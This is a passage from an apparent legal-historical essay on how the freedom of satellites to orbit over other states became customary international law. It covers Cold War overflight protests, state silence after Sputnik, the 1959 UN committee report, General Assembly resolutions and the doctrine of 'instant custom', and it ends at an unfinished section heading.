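The Soviet Union did object to two American overflight programmes of the same period. Project Genetrix sent unmanned camera balloons across the Soviet bloc in early 1956, and the U-2, a high-flying spy plane with one pilot, followed that summer.

According to the U.S. State Department, RAND designed Genetrix for the Air Force because the United States lacked photographs and weather data from the Soviet bloc. The balloons were to drift from Europe across the Soviet Union on the prevailing winds. The department's *Circular Airgram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions* told senior diplomats to expect about 2,700 balloons at heights of 12 to 24 kilometres. Some 2,500 would carry cameras, and the other 200 would intercept electronic signals. Officially, the balloons were studying the weather, and the cover story mentioned the International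 Geophysical Year, which was also the public reason for the American satellite.

The Air Force released only 516 balloons. Soviet forces shot many down, and the Americans recovered 44 camera gondolas from the Pacific, according to CAFE's *The Ownership of the Upper Air*. The Soviet Union and its allies complained that the balloons endangered airliners and photographed targets. Moscow sent notes to Washington and to the countries that had hosted the launches, and it displayed captured balloons, cameras and transmitters to the world's press, according to the museum history *Giebelstadt, West Germany*.

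Secretary of State John Foster Dulles promised on 7 February 1956 to try to stop the balloons, without admitting that they were illegal. He called the ownership of the upper air "a disputable question under international law". That was a poor argument for balloons flying at 24 kilometres, since the annexes to the air treaties had counted balloons as aircraft since 1919. Eisenhower privately conceded that the balloons gave the Soviets "more legitimate grounds for irritation" than the results were worth, and in March he rejected an Air Force proposal for higher-flying balloons.

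The U-2 began crossing the Soviet bloc a few months later. Moscow complained in the Soviet Embassy's *Soviet Note No. 23* (1956), dated 10 July, that a twin-engine American bomber had entered from West Germany on 4 July. The plane was actually a U-2, which has one engine. Two days later Moscow took the matter to the UN Security Council in the USSR's *Letter dated 12 July 1956* (1956). Poland's ambassador protested in Washington on 16 July and Czechoslovakia sent a note on 21 July, according to another museum history, *Metz, France*. The Soviet and Polish protests described the flight paths in detail, and the U-2's own photographs showed fighters trying to intercept it. Eisenhower was dismayed because his advisers had told him that Soviet radar would detect very few of the flights.

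The flights continued until 1 May 1960, when a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 and the Soviets captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. The State Department first claimed that the plane had strayed across the border, then admitted on 7 May that it had been on a spying mission. At a meeting in Paris on 15 May, Khrushchev had an interpreter read French president Charles de Gaulle a statement calling sovereignty "sacred and inviolable", according to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of the Conversation* (1960). Khrushchev demanded that Washington condemn the flight, punish those responsible and promise to send no more. He added that Soviet forces would shoot down any foreign aircraft that flew over the country. On the first day of the summit conference that followed, he denounced American spying and walked out, according to the Eisenhower Library's *U-2 Spy Plane Incident*.

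Although the Soviet Union was not a party to the Chicago Convention, no state appears ever to have challenged its sovereignty over its airspace, according to *Some Legal Implications of the U-2 and RB-47 Incidents*.

On the day Khrushchev delivered that statement in Paris, his country launched the satellite that Glyn would later complain about. The blog post *This Day in Cold War History* (2010) quotes de Gaulle as telling Khrushchev that it "overflew the sky of France eighteen times without my permission", and asking how he, de Gaulle, could know that it carried no cameras. The number cannot be right for a single day, because a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth only about sixteen times a day, and by Orr-Ewing's count this one crossed Britain about twice a day. De Gaulle may have exaggerated, or someone may have misremembered the figure. He was answering Khrushchev's outrage over the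 U-2, not asking the Soviet Union to keep its satellites away from France. The CIA's *General de Gaulle in Action* defends the U-2 with a similar comparison, noting that Soviet satellites had already passed over the United States.

The balloons and the U-2 differed from Sputnik in several ways at once:

| | Genetrix balloons | U-2 | Sputnik 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 12–24 km (planned) | About 21 km | 215–939 km |
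| Purpose | Photography and signals interception | Photography | Science and prestige |
| Secrecy | Cover story about weather research | Secret, with a false explanation after the loss | Public announcement and open radio signals |
| Could states below respond? | Yes, Soviet forces shot many down | Soviet radar tracked it from 1956, and a missile hit one in 1960 | Some could track it, but none could stop it |
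| Reaction | Protests, after which Washington stopped | Protests in 1956 and 1960 | No known government protest |

The two protested programmes flew low, spied and operated in secret, so the protests do not show which of these features mattered most. Governments may have accepted Sputnik because they believed it was above their airspace, or equally because they saw it as a harmless scientific instrument whose owner had announced it. A government with either belief would have kept silent in October 1957.

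The U-2 is a better test of whether states kept silent about Sputnik because they could not respond. Soviet fighters could not reach the U-2 in July 1956, yet Moscow protested within a week, so helplessness alone does not explain the silence. It may still have mattered, because a protest against the balloons or the U-2 had some prospect of success. The Soviet Union could press the countries that hosted American bases, and it hoped to catch the aircraft eventually. A protest could not have brought Sputnik down or changed its course.

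### The reported East German protest

A spy satellite would be a better test of whether height made the difference. Terrill reports that East Germany protested against American military reconnaissance satellites at about the time the State Department was drafting a presidential proclamation that such satellites were lawful. The nearest reference in his book is to an American memorandum of 11 December 1958, which seems too early because the United States had not yet launched a reconnaissance satellite.

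Terrill may have had in mind a talk on East German radio on 2 March 1959, two days after the United States launched Discoverer I. In *Discoverer I Points Up U.S. War Aims*, Seidel (1959) called Discoverer I the first American military satellite and accused Washington of espionage over the Soviet Union. He complained that the Americans had fired it "without even talking to other states" beneath its path. The Soviet Union had not consulted those states about its satellites either, and Seidel boasted in the same talk that Sputnik III was still circling the globe. He also reported that tracking stations had lost all trace of Discoverer I, which may never have reached orbit.

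A commentator's broadcast, even on state-controlled radio, is not a diplomatic protest. East Germany would have struggled to make one, because the United States did not recognise it as a state and it did not join the United Nations until 1973. If Terrill's remark is based on Seidel's talk, it does not contradict the usual account of Sputnik, because the talk came seventeen months later and attacked a different country's satellite, mainly for spying.

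The Soviet government, too, had made no formal protest about Tiros, an American weather satellite that took photographs, though Soviet newspapers and radio had accused American weather and communications satellites of spying, according to the U.S. Special National Intelligence Estimate *Probable Reactions to U.S. Reconnaissance Satellite Programs* (1960). The analysts expected that if Moscow protested against a reconnaissance satellite, it would call the spying illegal and hostile but would not claim sovereignty over outer space.

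## Did the silence amount to legal acceptance?

Governments' failure to protest helps to make law only if they kept quiet because they thought the flight was lawful, or if the law may treat them as though that were their reason. The silence over Sputnik easily meets some parts of the legal test for this and barely meets others, and the result differs from one country to another.

### The test

The current test for treating silence as evidence of legal acceptance comes from the International Law Commission (2018), a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly to clarify and develop international law. Its conclusions on customary law are not binding, but they draw together a century of court decisions. Under Conclusion 10, paragraph 3, a "failure to react over time to a practice" may serve as evidence of *opinio juris* (acceptance of the practice as law) if the silent states were "in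 a position to react" and the circumstances "called for some reaction".

The commission's commentary explains both conditions, which are meant to exclude silence that has nothing to do with the law. Circumstances may call for a reaction when a practice affects a state's interests or rights, usually for the worse. A state is in a position to react if it knows of the practice, or the practice is so public that it must be assumed to know, and it has had enough time and ability to act. Even then, a state may offer another explanation for its inaction.

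It is fair to apply a 2018 text to the events of 1957, because most of the cases it is based on were already available to lawyers at the time. In *Lotus* (1927), a French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkey had prosecuted a French officer. France argued that only the country whose flag a ship flies may prosecute after a collision, and that other countries had rarely tried. The Permanent Court of International Justice answered that such abstention shows a legal rule only if states abstain because they feel a duty to. But the judges gave some weight to silence. Italian and Belgian courts had claimed jurisdiction over foreign ships' crews after earlier collisions, and the judges thought it "hardly probable" that France and Germany would have failed to protest if they had considered this unlawful.

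No state shot Sputnik down, but that is not evidence of a duty to leave satellites alone, because no state was able to shoot one down. States' failure to complain is better evidence, since complaining was easy.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) dealt with silence in *Anglo-Norwegian Fisheries* (1951). Norway had drawn straight lines between points on its outer coast and reserved the waters inside for its own fishermen. Britain said it had not known of this system, which went back to a decree of 1869. The judges did not believe that a sea power with fishing interests in the North Sea could have missed the decree, and they held Britain's long silence against it.

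In *Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962), the ICJ was harsher on a state that had stayed silent. Siam, now Thailand, lacked the technical skill to map its border with French-ruled Cambodia, so it asked French officers to prepare the maps. One map departed from the watershed line that a 1904 treaty prescribed and placed an ancient temple on the Cambodian side. Siam received the map and did not object. Half a century later, the court held that Siam had accepted the border as drawn.

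In *State Silence as Acceptance*, Danae Azaria (2024) calls this kind of inference a presumption. She points out that a court cannot know what a silent government thought but still has to decide the case. Courts lean towards acceptance for two reasons. Governments are usually quick to protest when someone challenges their rights, so silence most likely means acceptance. States also need to know where they stand, and the law allows some mistakes about what a government really believed for the sake of that stability. Because mistakes are possible, she argues that silence has no legal meaning by default and counts as acceptance only under strict conditions. In *Inferring a ‘dispute’ from state silence*, Azaria (2024) argues that silence can even count as disagreement when a court must decide whether two states are in dispute.

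### The argument for implied consent

Andrew Haley, then general counsel of the American Rocket Society, argued that silence meant consent before any satellite had been launched. In a long paper written after the White House announced its project in 1955, he claimed that the United States could assume other states' tacit consent if none protested, especially none of those taking part in the International Geophysical Year (IGY). In November 1957 Pépin applied the same reasoning to Moscow, which had announced its plans repeatedly without drawing a protest. By 1978 the argument had been extended to satellites in general. The Space Studies Institute's report of that year, *SPS International Agreements*, describes a new customary rule that satellites move in outer space, inferred from the lack of formal objections from the states beneath them.

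Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Governments knew that satellites were passing over their territory.
2. The flights touched a right that these governments claimed, namely exclusive authority over their airspace.
3. The governments were able to object.
4. They did not object.
5. Their silence therefore accepted the flights as lawful.

Knowledge is the easiest step to establish, because Moscow announced Sputnik, newspapers everywhere reported it, and anyone with a suitable radio could hear it. If Britain was expected to know about a Norwegian fishing decree, every foreign ministry can be expected to have known about Sputnik. By contrast, Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why Silence Isn't Always Golden* casts doubt on whether silence about secret espionage can show that espionage is lawful, because a government cannot react to an operation it has never heard of.

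It is also fairly certain that no state objected. But in *State silence in international law*, a talk to government legal advisers at the Council of Europe, Azaria (2026) warns against presuming that a state has been silent merely because its statements are hard to find. Most of what historians know about reactions to Sputnik comes from American, British and Soviet records. A forgotten protest from another government may yet turn up, but one that nobody noticed would have done little to stop a rule from forming.

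The silence also has to last for a reasonable time. Sputnik 1 stayed in orbit for 92 days. Courts have fixed no minimum, and their decisions vary. In the *Gulf of Maine* case (1984), the ICJ considered almost five years of American silence about Canadian exploration permits too short, while Azaria reads the *Temple* judgment as accepting two years. No court has inferred a general rule from three months. Anyone who relies on implied consent therefore also has to count the satellites that came after Sputnik 1, up to the first UN resolution on the subject in December 1961, a period of a little over four years. The commission requires no particular duration for a general practice, provided that states have had time to respond.

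A distinction that the British lawyer I. C. MacGibbon drew in 1957, and which Azaria discusses, gives the argument some support. Some rights require other states to do something. If foreign ships had a right to be rescued, coastal states would have to send lifeboats, and one would want evidence that they felt legally bound to. A right to pass overhead only requires the states below to put up with it, and MacGibbon thought that continued acquiescence might be enough to establish such a rule without separate proof of *opinio juris*. The commission did not adopt his distinction, but it suits satellites well. It also suits space law because, as Nie and Yang point out in *Revisit the Concept of International Custom in International Space Law*, only a handful of states have ever conducted space activities, so most of the evidence has to come from the attitudes of the others.

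The list omits a step, however. Azaria finds that silence counts as acceptance only when it responds to a legal claim. A state can make the claim in words or by its conduct, but the claim must be definite and the state must maintain it consistently. In *Somalia v. Kenya* (2021), the ICJ refused to hold that Somalia had accepted a sea boundary by silence, partly because Kenya's own laws contradicted the boundary it claimed.

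A government that wanted to accept the Soviet legal position in October 1957 would have had trouble identifying it. No known Soviet note asserted a right to orbit over other countries. A Soviet jurist wrote in a newspaper that sovereignty stopped at the greatest height aircraft could reach, but the Soviets also maintained for a time that the countries had passed under Sputnik, rather than Sputnik over them. Pépin suggested a third possibility, that Moscow had never joined the Chicago Convention and had not recognised the customary rule behind it.

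The Soviet Union sent Sputnik around the Earth 1,440 times without asking any state for consent, which arguably amounts to a claim that no consent is necessary. I think most lawyers would concede this point.

The conduct still does not show whether the claim rested on the satellite's height, its scientific purpose or something specific to the Soviet Union.

### Other reasons for keeping quiet

Lawyers and officials have explained the silence in at least five other ways. Each casts doubt on a different step of the argument and would lead to a different rule.

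| Why governments kept quiet | What becomes doubtful | Freedom that would follow |
|---|---|---|
| They had agreed to a scientific programme | That they accepted satellites in general | Scientific satellites, until the end of 1958 |
| They could not stop a satellite | That they were able to object | None in law, only passage until somebody can prevent it |
| The satellite was harmless | That the flight called for an objection | Satellites that do no harm |
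| They hoped to launch their own | That they were expressing a view of the law | A mutual freedom among likely launching states |
| Sovereignty never reached so high | That the flight touched a right | All satellites at that height, whatever they carry |

Limited consent was a common explanation at the time. Maier (1957), in *How High the Moon*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, turned to the IGY agreements as soon as he raised the problem of sovereignty. At the United Nations in late 1958, some delegates said that every launch so far had taken place under the IGY and might be unobjectionable for that reason alone. The American and Soviet governments both suggested the same at times.

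The facts fit this poorly. When Sputnik 1 went up, Moscow announced that it was a special test satellite and not part of the IGY. The IGY was also run by scientists, whose conduct does not count as state practice under the commission's conclusions. The American government had been careful to join only on terms that implied no need for consent. Above all, the IGY ended on 31 December 1958, and most governments stayed silent as satellites continued to fly in 1959.

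The argument from helplessness is closest to Shawcross's remark that no state could detect or intercept a satellite, which he used to show that space cannot be owned. But the commission's condition concerns the ability to react, and a state can protest through diplomatic channels even if it cannot intercept the craft, as Moscow did in its early complaints about the U-2. The ICJ also made no allowance for Siam's lack of mapmakers. Azaria concludes that technical weakness may affect what a state can be expected to know, but does not excuse its silence once it knows.

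When governments discussed the commission's work, one delegation reasonably urged extreme caution, because the rule could overburden states without the means to respond and so favour those with more resources. Azaria makes a similar criticism of Hersch Lauterpacht, who argued in 1950 that coastal states had acquired rights over the seabed off their shores because the leading sea powers had openly claimed them and nobody had protested. Lauterpacht even thought that states had a duty to protest. Azaria objects that he ignored the smaller states, which were bound to be silent in most such cases. Smaller states were likewise bound to be silent about space, where two governments did all the early launching.

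No government seems to have officially given Sputnik's harmlessness as its reason for keeping quiet, though the American planners had counted on such a reaction when they chose a small scientific satellite. Cheng (1983), in *The Legal Status of Outer Space and Relevant Issues*, wrote that states were generally "well disposed" towards early space flights and that the space powers took advantage of this to establish a rule. Sputnik did cause alarm, but mostly about the rocket that had launched it, which could also carry a warhead. The satellite itself did nothing to the people below. If a government said nothing for that reason, it had no need to decide whether the flight was lawful, and its silence is weak evidence of how it would have reacted to a satellite carrying a camera.

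The hope of launching one's own satellite certainly explains General LeMay's reply to his staff officers. Others may have shared it. Pépin reported in November 1957 that the Germans had also announced plans to launch satellites within two years. This motive is compatible with implied consent. A government that plans to fly over its neighbours needs the flights to be legal, or it will face protests itself, so self-interest gives it a reason to accept the rule. In the *Asylum* case (1950), the ICJ declined to find a custom where states had respected asylum out of "convenience or simple political expediency". The commission likewise requires more than a convenient habit, but it excludes only practice that rests *solely* on such motives. The hope of a launch therefore supports implied consent for the few states that expected to reach orbit, and is irrelevant to the rest.

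The last and most fundamental explanation is that governments may have had nothing to consent to. Pépin, Shawcross and Jenks all held that sovereignty did not extend to where satellites fly, and McDougal's *Artificial Satellites*, which appeared before the launch, had found no treaty rules that applied to outer space. If the flight affected no right, nobody needed to protest, and the silence proves little. If it did affect a right, anyone who argues from silence has to explain why so many governments gave it up without getting anything in return. Pépin used both arguments in the same lecture. A lawyer may offer them as alternatives, but the silence cannot show both that states waived a right and that they never had one.

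The silence may still show something that the two positions have in common. In the *Fisheries* case, the ICJ treated the lack of opposition as a sign that other states did not consider Norway's system contrary to international law, and it did not need to know why they had not objected. By the same reasoning, the silence after Sputnik suggests only that few governments thought a small scientific satellite illegal.

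The silence of 1957 is compatible with two rules, and the difference between them matters once someone launches a different kind of satellite. In Cheng's version, all satellite orbits lie in outer space, so national airspace cannot extend above the lowest point at which any satellite has orbited. Because this rule depends only on where a satellite is, it protects a spy satellite as fully as a scientific one. A rule based on consent protects only the kind of flight to which states consented.

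### The United States, India and Nigeria

The United States was better placed to protest than almost anyone. It tracked the satellite, had an embassy in Moscow and claimed complete sovereignty over its own airspace. It stayed silent because it wanted to fly its own satellites over the Soviet Union, but that private motive might not have mattered to a court. The British lawyer Michael Akehurst argued in the 1970s that what counts is what a state says or does not say in public, not what it secretly believes. Judged by its public record in October 1957, the United States had accepted the flight.

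The State Department then made that record less clear. On 14 May 1958 its legal adviser, Loftus Becker, told a Senate committee that it was a "misconception" that the events of the IGY had deprived the United States of its right to protest or act against satellites. His testimony appears in a document released in 2015 by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites. Becker also advised Congress not to rush to limit American sovereignty, because such a decision would be permanent. His testimony comes close to a reservation of rights, which is a statement that tolerating conduct now does not mean accepting it as legal.

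On the day Becker testified, the United States had three satellites in orbit and had asked nobody's permission for them. His position made some sense, because a government can want both the freedom to orbit and the option of objecting to a dangerous satellite. But his position makes American silence about Sputnik poor evidence of what Washington accepted. The American launches are much better evidence, since a state that openly sends satellites over other countries can hardly call it illegal when others do the same.

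India had been independent for ten years and was a party to the Chicago Convention, so it claimed sovereignty over its airspace. It would not launch even a small research rocket until 1963. After the *Temple* judgment, its lack of rockets would not excuse its silence, because the government could read about Sputnik in the newspapers and could have sent Moscow a note.

India also had reasons to stay quiet that had nothing to do with space law. In February 1957 the Soviet Union had vetoed a Security Council resolution on Kashmir that India opposed, and a quarrel over a scientific satellite would have been an odd response to that support. There is no direct evidence that this influenced anyone in Delhi. Azaria's project asks about this sort of motive in an anonymous questionnaire for government legal advisers, which lists eleven non-legal reasons for silence. Between them, the respondents had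 experienced all eleven, although none came from the Asian and Pacific group. Azaria adds that courts have rarely accepted such reasons as an excuse.

India's silence in October 1957 therefore meets the conditions of knowledge and ability to react, but it is doubtful whether an 84-kilogram radio transmitter called for a reaction. The case for acceptance grew stronger each year as more satellites crossed India, including some with no connection to the IGY. By the end of 1961 a court could reasonably have counted India among the states that accepted the practice, though it would still have been presuming what the government thought.

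Nigeria was a British colony until 1 October 1960, so only Britain could have protested when Sputnik passed over Lagos. It is unclear whether Britain's silence counts as Nigeria's, and two cases that Azaria discusses suggest different answers. In a 1998 arbitration between Eritrea and Yemen, the tribunal suggested that it might be unreasonable to hold Eritrea to Ethiopia's failure to protest while Ethiopia ruled it. But the tribunal's reason was that the Ethiopian regime had been close to collapse in a civil war, and Britain was in no such position in 1957. In the *Temple* case, Cambodia won because Siam had failed to object to a French map while Cambodia was under French protection. An independent state can therefore benefit from colonial diplomacy, and perhaps be bound by it too.

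Both of those disputes were about territory, however, and territory passes to a new state with its legal history attached. That rule should not extend to opinions about the law, because whether a custom exists depends on how widely states accept it. Counting Britain's view once for Britain and again for each of its colonies would overstate that acceptance, so Nigeria's silence before independence should not count.

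From October 1960 Nigeria was independent and could state its own position. It soon gave stronger evidence of acceptance than silence by hosting a tracking station at Kano for the first American flights with astronauts on board. Under the commission's conclusions, a state can exempt itself from a customary rule only by objecting clearly and persistently while the rule is still forming. Nigeria therefore had the same chance as any other state to oppose the freedom to orbit if the rule was still forming at independence, but if it was already law in September 1960, Nigeria came under a rule on which it had never had a say.

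## When did the freedom become law?

Whether Nigeria had a say in the freedom to orbit depends on which event made that freedom law. The possible events range from the launch of Sputnik in 1957 to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Between the two, the UN General Assembly passed several resolutions on outer space, and one of its committees wrote a report. The Assembly's resolutions on such subjects are recommendations rather than binding law, so they matter legally mainly as evidence of what the governments that voted for them believed the law was.

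### A rule that "may have been initiated"

The Assembly first dealt with satellites on 14 November 1957, in resolution 1148, which was about disarmament. Christol's *The International Law of Outer Space* reprints the relevant clause, which urged the governments negotiating over arms to agree on a joint study of an inspection system to ensure that states sent objects through outer space "exclusively for peaceful and scientific purposes". The clause contains nothing about the consent of the countries below. Delegates may have assumed that satellites would keep flying, but governments could support inspection without having decided that the flights were lawful.

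In December 1958 the Assembly set up a temporary committee of 18 states to report on, among other things, the legal problems of exploring space. Five of them stayed away. The Space Studies Institute lists them as the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland, India and the United Arab Republic, then a union of Egypt and Syria. The Soviet Union called the committee "one-sided". According to a United Nations record, the Soviet Union had proposed a preparatory group a month earlier with eleven members, four from the Soviet bloc and three from the West. India and the United Arab Republic thought that a space committee without the Soviet Union could do nothing useful.

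Only thirteen states approved the report of 14 July 1959, and much of its legal content came from the United States. According to van Eijk (2025), in *The exclusive making of space law*, the American delegation arrived with a draft of the main legal findings, and a working group of Britain, France, Mexico and Japan approved it within twelve days.

In paragraph 9 the committee observed that since the start of the International Geophysical Year, countries throughout the world had "proceeded on the premise" that satellites were permissible, whatever territory they passed over. It believed that this practice may have begun "the recognition or establishment" of a generally accepted rule. Under that rule, every state could in principle explore and use outer space "on conditions of equality", subject to international law and to any agreements that governments had made or might make later.

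The committee was very cautious about the rule itself. It said only that the rule's "recognition" or "establishment" may have been initiated, so the rule was not yet in force and might not even have begun to form. With both words available, the delegates did not have to choose between the view of Pépin and Jenks that space had always been free, which fits "recognition", and the view that governments had given up a right, which fits "establishment". The committee was much less cautious about the facts, attributing a shared premise to countries throughout the world when most governments had said nothing.

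The committee pointed out that its instructions covered only peaceful uses. It did not write that space was free only for those uses, and it did not discuss military satellites. The phrase "conditions of equality" is a condition of the rule, and means that the freedom belonged to every state, including those with no rockets. The mention of future agreements left room for governments to restrict the freedom later.

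The committee did not extend the freedom to airspace. It advised launching states to make arrangements with any country whose airspace a returning spacecraft might enter. It listed the free use of space among the problems ready for early treatment, but thought the question of where space begins could wait. It added that a comprehensive code would be premature, much as the American delegation had argued in Caracas in 1956.

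The draft recommended studying the law of the air, the sea "and other regions of the Earth" for useful comparisons. *The United Nations Ad Hoc Committee* (1959), a note in an American law journal, records that Argentina had the last phrase removed. It quotes Argentina's representative as explaining that the report tended to treat space as common to all, and that nobody should draw the same conclusion about Antarctica, where Argentina claimed territory.

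In boycotting the committee, the Soviet Union was objecting to the distribution of seats, not to the freedom to orbit, which it was using at the time. India's absence does more to undermine the phrase "generally accepted", because India was a large country under the orbits with no satellite of its own. Later in 1959 all five absentees joined seven other states in sponsoring a draft resolution on the subject, *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee* (1959). But in resolution 1472, which made the space committee permanent that December, the Assembly did not mention the report, so it neither endorsed nor rejected paragraph 9.

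### From guidance to treaty

On 20 December 1961 the Assembly, which by then had 104 members, unanimously adopted resolution 1721, which commended two principles to states "for their guidance". The first was that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to outer space. The second was that every state may freely explore and use outer space and celestial bodies, and that no state may appropriate them. The resolution omitted the qualifier "may have been" that had been used in 1959.

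In the same resolution the Assembly asked states that launched satellites to report them promptly for a public registry. This is evidence that governments did not think satellites needed their consent to pass overhead. A government that regarded them as trespassers would have wanted to be asked before the launch, but the Assembly asked only for reports afterward.

Negotiations over a fuller statement took two more years, partly because the Soviet Union wanted a ban on spying from orbit. In December 1962 Britain proposed that the freedom should include "free navigation by means of space vehicles". This was the closest any of these drafts came to an express right to fly over other countries, but the phrase was dropped. In September 1963 the Institut de Droit International, a private society of international lawyers, offered its own principles in *The Legal Regime of Outer Space* (1963), with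 Jenks as rapporteur. Under these principles, space is free for "exclusively peaceful purposes", a restriction that governments left out of their own statement of the freedom.

On 13 December 1963, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1962, which solemnly declared nine principles by which states "should be guided". On the same day, in resolution 1963, it recommended that governments consider putting such principles into "international agreement form, in the future as appropriate". This recommendation suggests that delegates did not think they had just created binding law, but it does not prove it, since governments sometimes write a treaty to record rules that already bind them.

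The treaty followed in January 1967. Article I allows all states to explore and use outer space freely, and Article II bars national appropriation by claims of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Lee and Freeland (2003) compare the two texts in *The Crystallisation of General Assembly Space Declarations into Customary International Law* and show that both articles come almost unchanged from the first three principles of 1963.

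| Text | How it describes the freedom | Equality | Limit to peaceful uses | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 report, paragraph 9 | A rule that may have begun to form | Yes | Committee considered nothing else | No |
| Resolution 1721 (1961) | A principle for states' guidance | Not mentioned | Peaceful uses only in the preamble | No |
| Resolution 1962 (1963) | A principle that should guide states | Yes | None in the principle itself | No |
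| Outer Space Treaty, Article I (1967) | A legal right | Yes | None in Article I | Yes, on the parties |

Of these texts, only the 1959 report mentions flying over another country's territory. In theory, a government could have voted for both resolutions, signed the treaty and still claimed that its airspace reached up to 1,000 kilometres, and that most satellites were therefore not in outer space. The texts worked because hardly any government wanted to argue this.

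### Judge Lachs and the unprotested launches

Another view is that the freedom came from the launches themselves. Its best-known statement comes from *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969), in which the ICJ had to say how West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands should divide the bed of the North Sea. Denmark and the Netherlands relied on the rule in a 1958 convention that the boundary runs at an equal distance from each coast. West Germany had signed the convention but not ratified it, so the other two states had to show that the rule had since become customary law, and they did not persuade the majority of the judges.

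In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Lachs*, the Polish judge Manfred Lachs argued that law now had to keep pace with technology, and gave spaceflight as an example. The first spacecraft had crossed states' airspace and circled above them, "yet the launching States sought no permission, nor did the other States protest". He wrote that this was how freedom of movement "into outer space, and in it" became law "within a remarkably short period of time".

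Lachs knew the subject well, having chaired the legal subcommittee of the UN space committee from 1962 to 1966, while governments were negotiating the 1963 declaration and the treaty. Yet he credited the launches and mentioned neither text. He needed an example of custom that had formed quickly from practice, and crediting years of drafting would have done little for his argument. The passage is also a brief aside in a dissent, on a question that neither side had asked the court to decide, and Lachs gave no date.

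Scholars have nevertheless long relied on the opinion. Van Eijk calls free access the first customary rule of space law and cites only this opinion as support. Lee and Freeland quote the same passage, and later rely on it when they suggest that freedom of movement may already have been law by 1963. The apparent agreement among several authorities therefore rests partly on one judge's remark.

His account of how custom begins is more valuable than the remark. Custom requires *opinio juris*, which seems impossible for the first state to try something new, because no rule exists yet for it to believe in. Lachs called it "a fiction" to demand such a belief from the state that starts the practice. A custom may begin when a government acts voluntarily, confident that others will accept or imitate what it does. Others then respond, and some later join in because they think it is the law. This is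 close to what Eisenhower's officials had hoped for in 1955.

On this account, the two superpowers' launches were only the first step. Lachs also insisted that no general rule can come from "the fiat of one or of a few", and that states of all continents and political systems have to take part.

### Bin Cheng's question mark

In 1965 Bin Cheng, who taught law at University College London, published an article asking whether the UN's space resolutions were "instant" international customary law. He concluded that they were not, though many people have assumed the opposite.

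Cheng thought that *opinio juris* was the only essential element of custom and that the other element, general practice, served as evidence of it. Mejía-Lemos (2015) explains in *Some considerations regarding "'Instant' International Customary Law", fifty years later* that this is why custom could form so quickly. If a shared belief about the law is enough, a custom can form as soon as states clearly share that belief, and one way they can show it is by voting in the General Assembly. The resolution still does not bind anyone by itself. It is evidence of the law, much as the minutes of a meeting where everyone acknowledges a debt are good evidence of the debt but do not create it.

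The answer then depends on what the states acknowledged. In a 1946 resolution, the Assembly affirmed that genocide is a crime under international law, and Cheng regarded this as a finding about the law. In the space resolutions, by contrast, the Assembly offered principles for guidance, which Cheng concluded were not binding even on the states that had supported them. He predicted that the ban on appropriating celestial bodies "may in time" become customary law if UN members, including both superpowers, upheld it.

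Cheng complained that some of his critics seemed never to have seen the article and had ignored the question mark in its title. One French review called the article often cited and rarely read. The view people attribute to him is closer to that of the American lawyer Louis Sohn. Lee and Freeland quote Sohn as writing that UN declarations "actually establish new rules of international law binding upon all States".

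The main objection to Cheng's theory is that custom needs practice as well as belief. The International Law Commission requires both, and the British judge Robert Jennings called instant custom "the ultimate contradiction in terms". Cheng replied that lawyers use other contradictory phrases, such as "maritime territory", without difficulty, but this defends only the term. His better argument was that international law has no legislature above the states, so a rule binds them only through their own consent, recognition or acquiescence. If they have all accepted a rule, it is hard to see why they should have to wait for years of practice.

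Critics answer that if universal agreement is enough, Cheng has described an unwritten treaty. The distinction matters because an agreement binds the states that made it, whereas a general custom also binds states formed later, as a great many were in the 1960s. Mejía-Lemos also finds that Cheng's theory does not fit how states and courts treat custom. I think the critics have the better case, at least where no practice exists at all.

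### Was there enough practice?

The freedom to orbit does not depend on Cheng's theory, because there was some practice to support it by the end of 1961. Dozens of satellites had crossed most of the world over four years. But two states had launched all of them, and France did not become the third country to put a satellite into orbit with its own rocket until 1965.

In the North Sea case, the majority accepted that a custom could form in a short time, but only if the practice was extensive and virtually uniform and included the states whose interests it specially affected. If only launches count as practice, two states are a weak basis for a rule that binds the whole world. Lee and Freeland suggest that spacefaring states might form a group with its own local custom, as the states of a region sometimes do. Such a custom might have allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to fly satellites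 over each other, but it could not have deprived Brazil or India of any right they had to keep satellites out.

The reply is that the states underneath were taking part too. Lachs pointed out that not every state has an opportunity to apply a given rule, so the evidence has to come from how the great majority of interested states behave. A country without rockets can do little more than let satellites pass, but Nigeria was not alone in doing more. In 1960 Mexico also agreed to host an American tracking station, and Britain did so on behalf of Zanzibar.

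This reply is good but incomplete, because silence remains ambiguous. Resolution 1721 helps because over a hundred governments, most of which had been silent on the subject, stated a position by voting for it. Launches by two states and a non-binding vote are each weak evidence of a general custom. Together they are much stronger, because the launches provide state practice and the vote a stated position.

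Another objection is that the Outer Space Treaty may have created the freedom. In the North Sea case, the ICJ recognised that a treaty may record an existing custom, complete one that was forming during the negotiations, or become custom later as other states follow it. Lee and Freeland think the last two may apply to the Outer Space Treaty, but they except freedom of movement, which may have been law already. If the freedom did not exist before the treaty, every satellite launched in the previous ten years had been trespassing several times a day. No government acted as though this were so, and the negotiators included no settlement of past violations.

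The treaty made the freedom far easier to prove. A party that protested against a satellite in 1968 would have contradicted its own commitment, so nobody would have needed to work out why it had kept quiet in 1957. More than 110 states have now joined the treaty, but custom still matters for the dozens that have not.

One way to settle on a date is to imagine a government first protesting at different times. In October 1957 it would have had a respectable case, because nobody could have cited a rule to rebut it. In the summer of 1959 Moscow or Washington could have cited a hedged paragraph from a committee that five states had boycotted. After 20 December 1961, the government would have had to explain why it had voted for the freedom it was now disputing.

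December 1961 is therefore probably the best date for when the freedom to orbit became binding on states in general, though a stricter lawyer could reasonably prefer a later one. Stephen Schwebel, then a lawyer at the State Department, treated a resolution as evidence of custom only if its purpose was to declare the law, every member supported it and states observed it in practice. Resolution 1721 meets the last two conditions but hardly meets the first, because it offered states guidance. The Japanese judge Kotaro Tanaka wanted such statements to be repeated, and this one was in 1963. Nigeria was independent and a member of the United Nations before any of these dates.

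### Who had a say?

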